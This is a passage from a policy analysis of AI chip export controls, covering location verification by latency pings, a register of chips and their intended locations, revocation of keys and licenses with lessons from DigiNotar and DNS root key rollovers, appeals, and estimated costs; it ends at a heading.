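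Writing the software will probably take longer than setting up the servers. If the operator has funding and the chips already support signed replies, writing and testing the software might take six to nine months, while the operator rents the first few dozen servers. A three-month trial without penalties would bring the total to 9 to 12 months. A network of 120 or more servers, with spare coverage in difficult countries, might take 12 to 18 months. During the trial, each of the 1,000 data centers would have to change its firewall settings, and the operator would learn which sites never reply fast enough.

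That schedule does not fit the deadlines in the June amendment unless someone starts early. The 155 days that could remain after Commerce chose a mechanism would be enough to rent servers but probably not to build and test the service. CSET recommends a testing period in which each responsible company picks its own form of location verification, with BIS deciding afterwards whether to mandate one. This would let companies with working tools begin on time, but BIS would have to compare results from several systems of uneven quality.

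### The system NVIDIA already runs

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in 2025, is the most advanced such tool and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The requirement NVIDIA announced on November 30, 2026 applies to "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out GPUs) outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes it as combining server telemetry, the data that machines report about themselves, with communication delays to judge whether chips are in authorized places.

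Voltgrid News points out several gaps in the announcement. It gives no date by which neoclouds must comply, no list of the chips covered, and no penalty for a company that declines. It says customers can use the tool for BIS audits but does not say whether BIS will see the data at other times. The strength of the requirement therefore depends on details that NVIDIA has yet to publish.

Many smuggling routes would also bypass it because they run through buyers that are not neoclouds, such as universities or shell companies that buy through resellers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, over four times the minimum number of GPUs that Fleet Intelligence covers. The estimate is uncertain because it includes a guess at undetected smuggling. The people most likely to divert chips are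 also the least likely to install the tool unless they have to, so growth in voluntary use is weak evidence about smuggling.

NVIDIA's reasons for acting also matter, since a company can withdraw a rule that it imposed on itself. ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026) notes that chief executive Jensen Huang was due to begin appearing before Congress the next day. Political pressure probably played a part. But NVIDIA is also creating a post of chief compliance officer. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the officer will answer to both Huang and the board. That would make it harder for the sales side to drop the requirement quietly.

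Fleet Intelligence still shows that a chip designer can persuade or oblige customers to run a location tool on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, which nobody had demonstrated when IAPS wrote its 2024 paper. It is weaker evidence about the cost or lead time of an independent network, because NVIDIA already had the attestation service, the customer relationships and the engineers. An independent operator would have to develop its own or rely on another organization's.

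### What the checks cannot catch

An owner who delays replies can only make a chip look farther away than it is. That widens the region where the chip might be, and a region that suddenly grows is suspicious. A better-equipped adversary might use an unusually fast private connection to make a chip look closer. IAPS considers this possible but expensive, and thinks investigators would have a fair chance of noticing it by examining the traffic's route. Its 2024 paper concluded that such checks should deter owners who fear being caught, but will not reliably stop a government that doesn't care whether it is caught.

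Attacks on the landmarks are more worrying because they could affect many sites at once. The 2024 IAPS paper cites research in which attackers who controlled a third of the landmarks shifted a machine's apparent position by about 700 kilometers. An error of that size would matter in Seoul, which is close to China, but not in São Paulo, which is far from any restricted country. The operator should therefore avoid putting landmarks inside restricted countries, where the authorities could seize them, even though servers there would improve the measurements.

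The checks also depend on each chip's key staying secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel) proposes identifying a GPU by small physical differences in its hardware, which an attacker cannot copy as easily as a key. The method recognized up to 100% of GPUs in small tests. It is not yet known whether it can pick out one chip among a million or still recognize a chip after years of wear.

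Pinging a chip can't show who is using it. If a Chinese company rents time on a GPU in Malaysia, the chip stays at its registered location, so controls on remote use need other evidence, such as customer records.

### Would tracking make chips less secure?

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, argued in an article of November 13, 2026 that a global tracking network could harm the security of the chips themselves. One of its two main points concerns the trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that holds the attestation keys and keeps data safe even from the machine's own operating system. The institute argues that using this area for location checks would add a network path into it, which would defeat its purpose.

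The article also disputes CSET's choice of where the chip should sign its replies. Ordinary software is the cheapest option but the least secure, while dedicated hardware is the most secure but cannot help with chips already sold. CSET prefers firmware as a compromise, but R Street considers it only the least bad option. That may be true, but it is a weak objection if a regulator wants to cover existing chips and the alternatives are worse.

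R Street overstates the first point. Remote attestation already requires the protected area to accept a random number from outside and return a signed answer, and NVIDIA's customers use it. A location check can use the same exchange, with the landmark timing the reply. In the IAPS design, the main processor handles the network connection, and the GPU only signs what it receives. Transformer reports that the method would not expose the data a chip is processing.

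New firmware can still contain new flaws, and a faster reply may require code that NVIDIA's present service does not have. If a regulator ordered the same firmware onto a million chips, an attacker who found one flaw could use it in 1,000 data centers. Independent review before release would reduce that risk, as would limiting the new code to a single function that signs short messages.

R Street also argues that the landmark servers would themselves be targets. Attackers could flood them with traffic, tamper with network delays, or put smuggled chips in areas where the location estimates are ambiguous. That last tactic exploits the coverage problem near borders, which more servers would only partly solve. IAPS replies to the concern about floods that a network spread over many regions and hosting companies would be very expensive to overwhelm, and that most such attacks last only hours,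 so the operator could repeat the checks afterwards. R Street does not mention that the operator would also hold an up-to-date list of network addresses for the world's AI data centers, which would interest spies and criminals. The operator would need to guard that list about as carefully as its signing keys.

In *The Chip Security Act: Separating Fact From Fiction*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, responds to NVIDIA's slogan against backdoors, kill switches and spyware by citing the clause under which the Act does not require a kill switch. This answers the fear of a deliberate kill switch but not R Street's concern about accidental weaknesses, which a location feature can have even if it cannot switch a chip off.

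R Street's warnings would matter much more if a failed check had automatic consequences. IAPS suggests that chips might eventually slow down or stop after failing verification, but only once the system has proved accurate and secure. An attacker who flooded the landmark servers with traffic could then disrupt lawful data centers in 40 countries, so the operator would need the same kind of grace periods and standby sites as a license issuer.

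## The register of chips and their intended locations

Interpreting a location check requires knowing where the chip is supposed to be. If a ping places a chip within 400 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur, it may be in the Malaysian data center it was meant for, but if the exporter said it was going to Brazil, it may have been diverted. Transformer's explanation of location checks also starts with a chip that should be in Malaysia. BIS often doesn't know a chip's intended location. Reuters quoted Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as saying that BIS has no idea which chips to investigate once they are overseas.

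Chips that don't answer pings are a bigger problem. The easiest way to avoid a ping is to keep the chip off any outside network, and the landmark operator will notice only if it has a list of chips that should be answering. If companies exported 1,000,000 chips and 950,000 reply, nobody will know to look for the other 50,000 without a record of the exports.

### What an entry must hold

The June 2026 amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives would let Commerce record each chip's location and current end user. Those two facts are enough to judge a ping, but an investigator tracing a missing chip also needs to know who sold it and to whom. A fuller entry for chip 4471 might look like this.

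| Field | Entry for chip 4471 | Who would supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Model, serial number and public key | Designer |
| Server | Serial number of the server that contains it | Server maker |
| Owner | Malaysian cloud company, and the people who control it | Buyer |
| Operator | Company that runs the machines | Owner |
| Site | Street address of the data center | Operator |
| License terms | Export license number, permitted users and conditions on resale | BIS |
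| Transfers | Date and parties of every sale | Seller and buyer |
| Status | In stock, in transit, installed, under repair or destroyed | Whoever holds the chip |

The owner, operator and site need separate fields because they may involve three companies. An investment fund can own chips that a cloud company runs in someone else's building, and any of the three could let the chips leave. The site should be a street address, even though pings are far too coarse to confirm one, because inspectors need to know where to go. The public key matters because a smuggler can peel the serial number label off a working chip and stick it on a broken one.

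### How the record breaks

Chip designers often don't sell to the company that will use the chip. Tavenner's interview with one of the CSET researchers describes a chip passing through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller first, with an opportunity for smuggling at each sale. Chip 4471 might be sold four times as it leaves a factory in Taiwan, goes into a server with seven other chips, sits in a distributor's warehouse in Singapore, and reaches the Malaysian cloud company through a reseller. Companies used to deal with this by having an employee watch the production run and follow the crates to their destination, according to Semiconductor Engineering, but this would be impractical for a million chips.

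The intended location is unknown for part of this journey. A distributor buying for stock has no end user yet, so the register can only show a warehouse and a date by which the distributor must report a sale. If the register allows chips to stay "in stock" indefinitely, smugglers will use that status to hide chips they have diverted.

Chips can also be hidden in larger deals. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted NVIDIA chips between July 2025 and January 2026 as part of multimillion-dollar contracts that went through companies without credentials. A sales record that listed only "computing equipment" would not show these chips, so each transfer notice has to list individual chips.

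A seller could also fail to report a sale. One remedy is to require both sides to confirm the sale and to hold the seller responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms. Honest resellers would then press their customers to confirm. This remedy wouldn't help if the buyer were a shell company willing to confirm anything.

The hardest change for the register to capture is the sale of a cloud company that owns chips, because the chips keep the same registered owner and address while control of them passes to someone else. Kondi describes the ownership of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of NVIDIA hardware from 2022 to 2025, as a network of people who may have ties to China. The register keeper would therefore need staff who can investigate companies, and a rule that owners report changes of control.

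### Repairs and replacements

Chips fail often enough to make repairs the largest source of changes to the register. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the GPUs or their memory interrupted training roughly 200 times in 54 days, a rate of about 8 faults per 100 chips per year. Many faults need only a restart, but if half led to a replacement, the example fleet would have about 40,000 replacements a year, or 110 a day.

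Replacing a broken chip changes two entries in the register, because the broken chip goes back to the server maker, perhaps in another country, and a chip with a different key takes its slot. A register that identified only servers would not show the swap. A dishonest owner could report a working chip as broken and sell it, so the register keeper should close a chip's entry only when the repairer confirms receiving the chip or a reliable witness sees it destroyed.

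A chip under repair also stops responding to pings. The June amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but only after "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. Too short a period would produce thousands of reports about broken hardware, while too long a period would give a smuggler time to get the chip out of the country. Thirty days seems a sensible start, with an immediate report if many chips at one site stop responding at the same time.

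### Who reports, and who is responsible

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) proposes notices of exports, re-exports and ownership transfers, which would supply the transfer history in the table above. BIS could require these notices under its existing powers, without waiting for the Chip Security Act.

Transfer notices would catch smuggling on some routes better than on others. CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Its model includes two routes. In the first, shell companies buy fairly small lots from resellers and ship them on. Transfer notices should help with this route because the reseller has to name the shell company, and BIS can see when the same new buyer appears in several sales. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company,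 buy large quantities directly, and divert a portion. That company can keep reporting itself as the owner, so only a location check or a physical count would reveal that some chips were missing.

If the duty to report a missing chip passed to each new owner, a smuggler who acquired the chip would be responsible for reporting the smuggling. To avoid this, CSET's September 2026 assessment recommends that the single entity that knows each chip's intended location also check where the chip actually is and report it if it is elsewhere, regardless of who owns it. That entity could be BIS, the chip designers or trusted third parties.

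The Senate version of the Chip Security Act, which Senator Cotton introduced in May 2025, was weaker. It would have required export license holders to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place or with the wrong user, but an exporter that never checks on its chips will rarely obtain such information. CSET's proposal is better because it requires the responsible entity to check on the chips. But it still depends on owners to say where they are taking their chips, so it also needs CNAS's notices and penalties for ignoring them.

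### Confidentiality and paperwork

A complete register would show who owns how much computing power and where, which would interest competitors, spies and thieves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers who found a flaw in the chips' security mechanism might obtain the locations of chips in government, military and critical infrastructure systems. The June amendment partly addresses this by exempting chips in the United States from its requirements, though the register could still include chips belonging to allied governments. The exemption also means that the register would have no record of chips that a smuggler bought from an American data center and secretly shipped abroad.

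In response to privacy concerns, the Center for AI Safety argues that location checks collect far less data than companies such as Nvidia already gather on their customers' chips, which includes power consumption and temperature. This is a good answer for any one chip, but a register would hold records on every designer's customers in one place, making a single theft more damaging. The keeper could limit the damage by giving landmark operators only each chip's public key and approximate location, and keeping owners' names in a separate system for investigators.

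Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, argued that the Act was not viable and risked doing more harm than good. One possible harm is paperwork, which would fall mostly on honest companies because smugglers would skip it or lie. The cost looks small, however. If the example fleet produced 45,000 changes a year (40,000 replacements and 5,000 sales or moves) and each took half an hour at $100 an hour, companies would spend about $2.3 million a year, or $2.30 per chip. A small reseller would spend more per chip than a large cloud company because it would need the same software and training for far fewer chips.

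### How long drug tracing took

The closest comparison with known dates is the Drug Supply Chain Security Act, a US law of November 2013 that requires companies to trace prescription drugs from the manufacturer to the pharmacy. The final stage, which requires them to exchange electronic records for individual packages, was originally due in November 2023, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA again delays Drug Supply Chain Security Act enforcement*. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then allowed a one-year "stabilization period", followed by further exemptions. The 2025 dates below come from Hogan Lovells' *DSCSA supply chain rules in 2026, and how upstream partners can de-risk*, and the latest date comes from APCI, a pharmacy cooperative.

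| Companies | Original deadline | Latest deadline | Time from the law to the latest deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers and repackagers | November 2023 | May 2025 | 11.5 years |
| Wholesale distributors | November 2023 | August 2025 | 11.75 years |
| Pharmacies with 26 or more full-time employees | November 2023 | November 2025 | 12 years |
| Smaller pharmacies | November 2023 | November 2027 | 14 years |

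Congress planned for ten of those years, so the overrun is between one and a half and four years. Manufacturers spent part of the planned time giving every package its own identifier. Their deadline was November 2017, but FDA delayed enforcement by a year. Recent AI chips already have serial numbers and keys, so a chip register could skip this stage.

Connecting the companies' computer systems caused much of the later delay. Drug tracing has no central register, and each company sends records to the next one in the chain. A company that was ready on time could still be unable to send its records because its customer wasn't ready. FDA's exemption for larger companies covered those that had connected with their immediate partners or could document that they had tried. If every company reports its chips to one central register, each needs only one connection, and a slow reseller doesn't hold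 up its suppliers.

Small companies would be a problem for a chip register, as they have been for drug tracing. FDA first gave small pharmacies until November 2026 to keep package-level records, then added another year. Pharmaceutical Commerce's *FDA Launches Small Dispenser Assessment, Grants DSCSA Exemptions* (2026) reports that they still lack the resources and systems to do so. FDA didn't begin formally assessing whether they could do the work until 2026, 13 years after the law passed. Becker's notes that the earlier extension also exempted the small pharmacies' trading partners where applicable. A similar exemption for small chip resellers would be much worse, because a smuggler can set up such a business in a few days.

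A chip register would also attract lobbying, and chip companies will have seen from drug tracing that deadlines of this kind can move. Postal's *DSCSA Update* credits the small pharmacies' exemption to more than ten years of advocacy by their trade association. Large companies also received exemptions in October 2024, although FDA had said that June that they would get no more time after November, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

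BIS could quickly copy one measure from drug tracing by barring sales of controlled chips to any buyer that had not enrolled in the register. Drug companies may trade only with authorized partners, and FDA has enforced this rule while the electronic tracing system was incomplete. ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* describes an April warning letter to a business that couldn't show it had traded only with authorized partners.

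A chip register should take far less time than drug tracing, which involves tens of thousands of pharmacies and billions of packages a year. The example fleet has a million chips, 1,000 sites and perhaps a few hundred traders. But some of the traders will lie, and they are in 40 countries, some of which restrict sending data abroad. The June amendment tells Commerce to work out how its rules would apply there.

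A first version of the register, with data from designers and export license holders, could probably open 9 to 12 months after funding arrives. Adding distributors, resellers and repairers might extend this to 18 to 30 months. Building the register would cost $4.1 million, which covers ten engineers and five data staff for a year and $500,000 for security tests. After that, 15 staff would cost $3.6 million a year, and hosting, audits and company ownership records perhaps another $1 million. These running costs come to $4.60 per chip per year. Six of the 15 staff would resolve conflicting records, which would allow two hours for each of 4,500 cases a year, or a tenth of all yearly changes.

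### Chips sold before the register opens

The designer is the best starting point for older chips because it knows which chips it made and who first bought them. Server makers could add later addresses from warranty and repair records, and owners could confirm which chips they still have. BIS can also search its old export licenses. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, which includes 100,000 GPUs, may supply some current locations. Voltgrid News points out that their share of NVIDIA's installed chips is unknown because the company has given no total.

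It is unclear whether Commerce could compel owners to supply information about chips they have already installed. The June amendment would let it verify chips that companies have already exported, but the duty to supply information covers chips "being exported, re-exported, or in-country-transferred". An owner who doesn't move an installed chip could argue that the duty doesn't apply. The duty would apply if the owner sold the chip to a new user in the same country. Designers could avoid the legal question by making warranty service and new orders conditional on enrolling old chips.

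Smugglers will mostly not enroll their chips, so investigators can search for smuggled chips among the unenrolled ones. How useful this is depends on how many honest owners enroll. Suppose that companies sold a million chips abroad before the register opened and that smugglers diverted 50,000 of them. If owners enroll 90% of the other 950,000 chips and smugglers enroll none, 145,000 chips are unenrolled and about a third of those are smuggled. At 98%, only 69,000 are unenrolled and nearly three-quarters are smuggled. Reminding honest owners to enroll could therefore narrow the search more than hiring extra investigators would.

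The least reliable entries would be for old chips without a protected key, such as NVIDIA's A100. Owners could enroll them by serial number, but nobody could check remotely that the number belonged to the machine that responded. Inspectors would have to check these chips in person, or the register keeper could accept that the entries rest on little more than the owner's word until the chips wear out.

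## Withdrawing trust from chips, keys and servers

When a key leaks or a chip disappears, someone has to update the computers that still trust it. Under location verification, those computers are the landmark servers, which are always online. Under offline licensing, the chip itself checks whether a license is genuine. It may have no network connection, and its owner may not want it to receive the update.

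### Five events and who handles them

| Event | Who needs to know | Who decides | Message | Effect on a disconnected chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone reports a diverted chip | BIS, register keeper, license issuer, designer | BIS | A flag on the chip's register entry | None until its license runs out |
| A chip's key leaks | Certificate authority, landmark operator, owner | Certificate authority | The certificate's serial number, on a revocation list | None, but servers reject the key wherever it turns up |
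| An attacker takes over a landmark server | Other landmarks, BIS, chips that connect to it | Landmark operator | A new signed list of trusted servers | It gets the new list when it next connects |
| The issuer withdraws a license | Owner, data center, register keeper | License issuer | A refusal to renew, with reasons | It halts when its allowance runs out |
| An authority loses its root key | Designers, server operators, issuers, auditors, owners | Key holder and BIS | A new public key, sent by a separate route | None, because servers hold the root; a lost license key needs new firmware |

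If chip 4471 is diverted, its certificate still identifies it correctly. Revoking the certificate would be a mistake, because landmark servers would then reject the chip's replies, which investigators might use to find out where it went. BIS should instead flag the chip's register entry, ask the landmark operator to keep pinging the chip, and have the issuer stop renewing any license for it.

Physical access to a chip may expose its key. A leaked key is harder on an honest owner, because once the authority revokes the certificate to block copies of the key, the real chip can't prove its identity either. New firmware gives an NVIDIA GPU a new attestation key, but that helps only if the chip's underlying permanent secret is still safe. Otherwise the owner must replace the chip or accept regular inspections.

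Hardware fingerprints, which Tee and Happel have tried only in small tests, might eventually offer another option. Those tests are too small to show that the error rate is low enough for a regulator. If a method makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence), so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error. Even at 0.1%, daily checks of the example fleet would wrongly reject 1,000 chips a day.

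The landmark operator should be able to drop a suspect server within minutes, without anyone's approval, because two other landmarks still cover each site. It then has to recheck the chips that the server helped clear. With 120 landmarks and three per chip, that is about 25,000 chips. At 20 pings per chip and 100 pings a second, the recheck would take less than an hour and a half. It would show where the chips are now, but not where they were while an attacker controlled the server.

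In Petrie's 2024 design, no command can cancel a license already on the chip, so the regulator can only refuse the next one, for example when a surprise inspection finds chips missing. Petrie also describes a version for chips without secure memory, in which the chip sends the regulator a fresh request each time it starts. Owners could not stockpile licenses for that version, but a chip could not restart while the issuer was down.

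The response to a lost root key depends on whether anyone else has it. If a fire destroys every copy, existing certificates keep working and the authority has time to create a successor. If a thief copies the key, every certificate below it is suspect. The authority can't announce a replacement in a message signed with the old key, because the thief could sign one too. The authority could prepare by creating a second root key at the start, storing it at another site, and giving landmark operators both public keys. Operators could then switch 120 servers to the second key in a few hours.

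### Lists, live checks, expiry and firmware

There are four main ways to withdraw trust. An authority can publish a signed revocation list, which servers download at intervals. It can run a live status service that a server queries during each check. It can issue certificates that expire within days and decline to renew them. The fourth way is for the chip designer to release new firmware that rejects the old key.

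| Method | Time to take effect | If the connection fails | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Hours to a day | The server uses its last copy | Chip certificates |
| Live status check | Seconds | The server must accept or reject without an answer | Decisions that can wait for a reply, such as renewing a license |
| Short-lived certificate or license | Up to its full length | It expires anyway | Landmark servers, chip licenses |
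| Firmware update | Weeks to years | Nothing changes | Flaws in firmware, keys built into the chip |

A list of revoked certificates is enough for chips. If the authority revoked 1% of the example fleet, the list would have 10,000 entries of 40 bytes each, or about 400 kilobytes, so every landmark could download it hourly. Let's Encrypt shut down its live status service in August 2025 and now relies on lists.

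Short-lived certificates expire without a revocation message, but whatever checks them needs the correct date. Landmark servers have reliable clocks. An owner might be able to set back the clock on a disconnected chip, but that would not extend one of Petrie's licenses, which expire after a set number of cycles instead of days.

A firmware update fixes a flaw only if it also raises the minimum version the chip accepts. Otherwise, as Petrie points out, the flawed version could remain exploitable indefinitely. The regulator should therefore ask for attestation that the minimum has gone up.

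Withdrawing trust faster generally requires more frequent contact. If landmark certificates lasted one day, a stolen one would soon be useless, but the whole network would stop a day after the certificate authority failed. Seven-day certificates that servers renew every day are a reasonable compromise, because engineers would have at least six days to repair the authority.

### How long a bad credential stays usable

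For a credential that simply expires, the longest exposure is roughly

*E* = *D* + *V*

where *D* is the time until someone detects the problem and acts on it, and *V* is the validity that remains at that point.

Suppose a smuggler diverts chip 4471 on March 1 and keeps it running nonstop. Officials notice and confirm the diversion by March 31, so *D* is 30 days. The owner loaded a 90-day license on March 21, before anyone knew to refuse it, so 80 days remain on March 31. The chip halts on June 19, 110 days after its diversion. In the worst case, the owner loads a new license on March 31, and the exposure is 120 days. A spare license would add another 90 days, and a grace period would add its own length.

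| License length | Longest exposure if detection takes 30 days | If detection takes 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| 7.7 days | 38 days | 13 days |
| 30 days | 60 days | 35 days |
| 90 days | 120 days | 95 days |

With 90-day licenses, the regulator gains more by shortening the license than by speeding up detection. Once licenses are weekly, most of the exposure comes from slow detection, and shortening them further would achieve little.

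### What happened to DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority that vouched for websites, including many of the Dutch government's. An intruder entered its systems in June 2011 and issued a false certificate for Google's websites on July 10. DigiNotar found and revoked a batch of false certificates on July 19, but missed the Google one and did not tell browser makers about the break-in. In August someone used that certificate to intercept the traffic of Gmail users in Iran. One user posted about a browser warning on a Google forum on August 28, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 50 days after the intruder issued it.

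Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar's records were incomplete, so it could not list the serial numbers of all the false certificates. Browser makers therefore began withdrawing trust from the whole company on August 29, which also stopped its legitimate customers' certificates from working. At the Dutch government's request, Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands for about a week so that agencies could get replacements. DigiNotar was bankrupt by September 20.

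A chip authority would have an advantage here because landmark servers can reject any certificate that doesn't match the register. The law would still need to require it to report break-ins promptly, since DigiNotar took 41 days after finding the first false certificates to revoke the one that did the most harm. It should also have an agreement with a second authority that can take over, because BIS might otherwise hesitate to withdraw trust from the only one it has.

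### Planned replacements take years

An authority can replace a key much more smoothly when nobody has stolen it, but it takes far longer.

| Replacement | Planning | Notice before the change | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First DNS root key | Talks began in 2013; ICANN created the new key in October 2016 | 3 months planned, 15 in practice | Switch in October 2018; last copy of the old key deleted in August 2019 |
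| Second DNS root key | ICANN discarded a 2023 key and created another in 2024 | 21 months | Switch in October 2026; revocation of the old key due in January 2027 |
| Secure Boot certificates | New certificates date from 2023 | 28 months from Microsoft's February 2024 announcement to the first expiry | Expiry from June to October 2026; some computers may never get replacements |
| DigiNotar | None | None, apart from the extra week in the Netherlands | Browser makers acted within days |

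The DNS root key protects the internet's address records. Internet providers check those records with machines called resolvers, each of which stores a copy of the root's public key. A resolver that had only the old key would fail after the root key changed. Most resolvers can update themselves, but they accept a new key only after receiving it with the old key's signature for 30 days. That delay stops someone who has stolen the old key from installing a new one immediately.

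Müller, Thomas and colleagues (2019) recount in *Roll, Roll, Roll your Root* that planning was slow partly because it stopped when the US government announced that it would give up oversight of the system, and did not resume until 2015. ICANN published the new key in the root on July 11, 2017, and planned to switch to it that October. In September, ICANN found that about 4% of some 12,000 reporting resolvers still had only the old key, and it postponed the switch two weeks before the planned date.

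The reports were hard to interpret. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) describes some resolvers that reported keys the root had never used and others that sent contradictory reports. During 2018, Müller and colleagues traced many of the worrying reports to a single company's private-network app, which had only the old key built in.

ICANN switched to the new root key on October 11, 2018, and most users noticed nothing. Of the 359 resolvers that showed clear signs of trouble, 218 recovered within an hour, 138 took longer, and three did not recover during the measurements. A worse problem followed when ICANN revoked the old key in January 2019. Faulty software began requesting the root's keys repeatedly, and requests to two of the root servers rose from 75 million a day to more than a billion. They fell sharply when ICANN removed the old key from the root in March.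 The planners had not foreseen this, so a chip authority should rehearse the revocation as well as the switch.

Machines that were offline also missed the revocation. ICANN marked the old key as revoked for ten weeks, and a resolver had to detect that mark for 30 days before deleting the key. Some software came with both keys installed, so any machine set up with it after February 20, 2019 kept the old one. By July 2019, almost 39% of reporting resolvers still had the old key, according to Müller and colleagues. Wessels and Arends put the share at about 3.5% in July 2026. A chip stored in a warehouse during those weeks would also miss the revocation. The authority should therefore keep every revocation on its list for as long as affected chips might return.

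ICANN gave much more notice the second time. IANA's *Update to DNSSEC trust anchors* (2024) announced the new key in July 2024, and the root carried it from January 2025. With such a long standby period, ICANN could also have switched early in an emergency. ICANN said that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had adopted the key by July 2026. Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reported in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that the switch went ahead on schedule on October 11, but that ICANN was still assessing reports of some affected systems four days later.

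A license issuer could also keep a standby key. The first firmware release would contain two public keys, and the issuer would lock the second private key away. If a thief stole the first private key, the issuer could immediately sign new licenses with the second, and each chip that loaded one could permanently stop accepting licenses signed with the first. Lawful chips would recover within one license period, without new firmware. The standby key would not stop smuggled chips from running on forged licenses, because those chips would never load a genuine one.

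Secure Boot checks the software a Windows computer starts with. Its original certificates date from 2011, so Microsoft knew the expiry dates for 15 years. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, the certificate that expired on June 24, 2026 authorizes changes to the computer's lists of trusted and revoked software. Notebookcheck, a technology news site, reports that Microsoft began sending replacements through Windows Update in January, and that the last of the old certificates was due to expire on October 19.

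Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a computer that misses the replacement still starts and works normally, but can't receive new revocations for its startup software. An attacker could then use a flaw that Microsoft has already fixed on other computers, and the owner may not notice. Some computers also need new firmware from their manufacturer, which may provide it only for models it still supports. On June 29, five days after the first expiry, Microsoft published advice for people who couldn't update.

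AI chips should be easier to update than Windows computers, since there are far fewer of them and professionals run them. But like Windows computers, they could stop receiving revocations without anyone noticing if the key that authorizes revocations expires before they are updated. Attestation reports should include the date of the chip's latest revocation list, so that a server can identify chips that have stopped receiving updates.

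### Evidence, emergencies and appeals

Failing even an accurate test is weak grounds for shutting down a site when few sites are guilty. Suppose 10 of the example fleet's 1,000 sites have diverted chips, and a location check flags 90% of guilty sites and 1% of honest ones. It would flag 9 guilty sites and about 10 honest ones. If a second test were equally accurate and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, about 8 guilty sites would fail both, and only about one in ten rounds of testing the whole fleet would have an honest site fail both.

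The standard of evidence should rise with the harm a mistake would cause. Repeated failed checks are enough to flag a register entry and send an inspector. To withdraw a site's license, the issuer should need two independent kinds of evidence, such as failed location checks and an inspector's count. Two slow replies over the same congested network would not count as independent. To establish that a chip key has leaked, the authority should look for technical proof, such as valid replies from two distant places at the same moment.

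Emergencies need a faster procedure with tighter limits. A duty officer acting alone could suspend one chip's certificate or one landmark server. Suspending a whole site should require two senior officials from different offices, and the suspension should lapse after seven days unless an independent reviewer confirms it. Without that deadline, a temporary suspension could last for months because nobody reviewed it.

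The owner should receive written notice that identifies the chips, gives the reasons and explains how to appeal. Investigators may have good reason to delay the notice if a smuggler could use it to move the chips in time, but they could deliver it when inspectors arrive. If some evidence is secret, the reviewer should see all of it and the owner should get a summary detailed enough to answer.

The reviewer should have to rule within about five working days. If the owner wins, the issuer has to supply new licenses, the register keeper has to remove the flag, and everyone who received the original notice should get a correction. The standard format for revocation lists allows both permanent revocations and temporary "holds", which the authority can lift. A hold is safer while an appeal is possible, because after a permanent revocation, a successful appeal would force the authority to issue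 new certificates.

### What a mistake would cost

Technical errors can withdraw trust as widely as officials can. On May 5, 2026, DENIC, which runs Germany's .de internet domain, carried out a routine key change that led to an outage. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) attributes the outage to an error in DENIC's own software, which made most .de signatures invalid and restricted access to German sites for about three hours. *When DNSSEC goes wrong* (Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley, 2026) explains that the technical standard required resolvers that check signatures to reject the invalid ones. Some operators temporarily turned off the check for .de, according to DENIC's *Technical issue with .de domains resolved*.

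Operators of chip systems would face the same pressure to turn off the checks, and a smuggler could take advantage while they were off. The authority could reduce the risk by sending each new revocation list to a few landmarks first and automatically holding any list that suddenly revoked more than, say, 0.1% of the fleet until a person approved it.

The harm from a wrongful shutdown depends mostly on how quickly someone corrects it. Suppose one large site holds 50,000 chips, or 5% of the example fleet, and each chip earns $2 an hour.

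| Time the site stays off | Lost computing |
|---|---|
| 3 hours, like the German outage | $300,000 |
| 5 days, for a fast appeal | $12 million |
| 62 days, BIS's average for an export license application in 2025 | $149 million |

An average site of 1,000 chips would lose $48,000 a day. These figures leave out interrupted training runs, penalties owed to customers and harm to anyone who relied on the site's services. Under location verification alone, a wrongly flagged site would lose no computing, but its suppliers might refuse new orders until BIS cleared it.

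Longer licenses give owners some protection from such mistakes. A site with 45 days left on its license would lose nothing if a reviewer corrected a refusal within a week, whereas a site on weekly licenses might already have stopped. Shorter licenses therefore make fast appeals more important.

A revocation and appeals office for the example fleet might need ten people: five to keep one person on duty around the clock, two engineers, two reviewers and a manager. At $240,000 per person, plus an assumed $300,000 for drills and security tests, the office would cost $2.7 million a year, or $2.70 per chip. Sharing the duty desk with the landmark operator could save up to $1.2 million a year. Certificate authority software already produces revocation lists, so the technical work might take three months. Writing the rules, hiring reviewers and rehearsing would more likely take 9 to 12 months. Setting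 up the office would cost about $1.7 million, which covers five staff for a year and $500,000 for software and testing.

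## Auditors and inspectors

A failed location check gives officials a reason to suspect a site, but inspectors still have to go there and count the chips. They also have to visit data centers that landmark servers can't reach, and audit the organizations that guard the keys and run the servers. Better software does little to speed up this work, because inspectors need visas, security clearances and permission to enter buildings.

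### The work that software can't do

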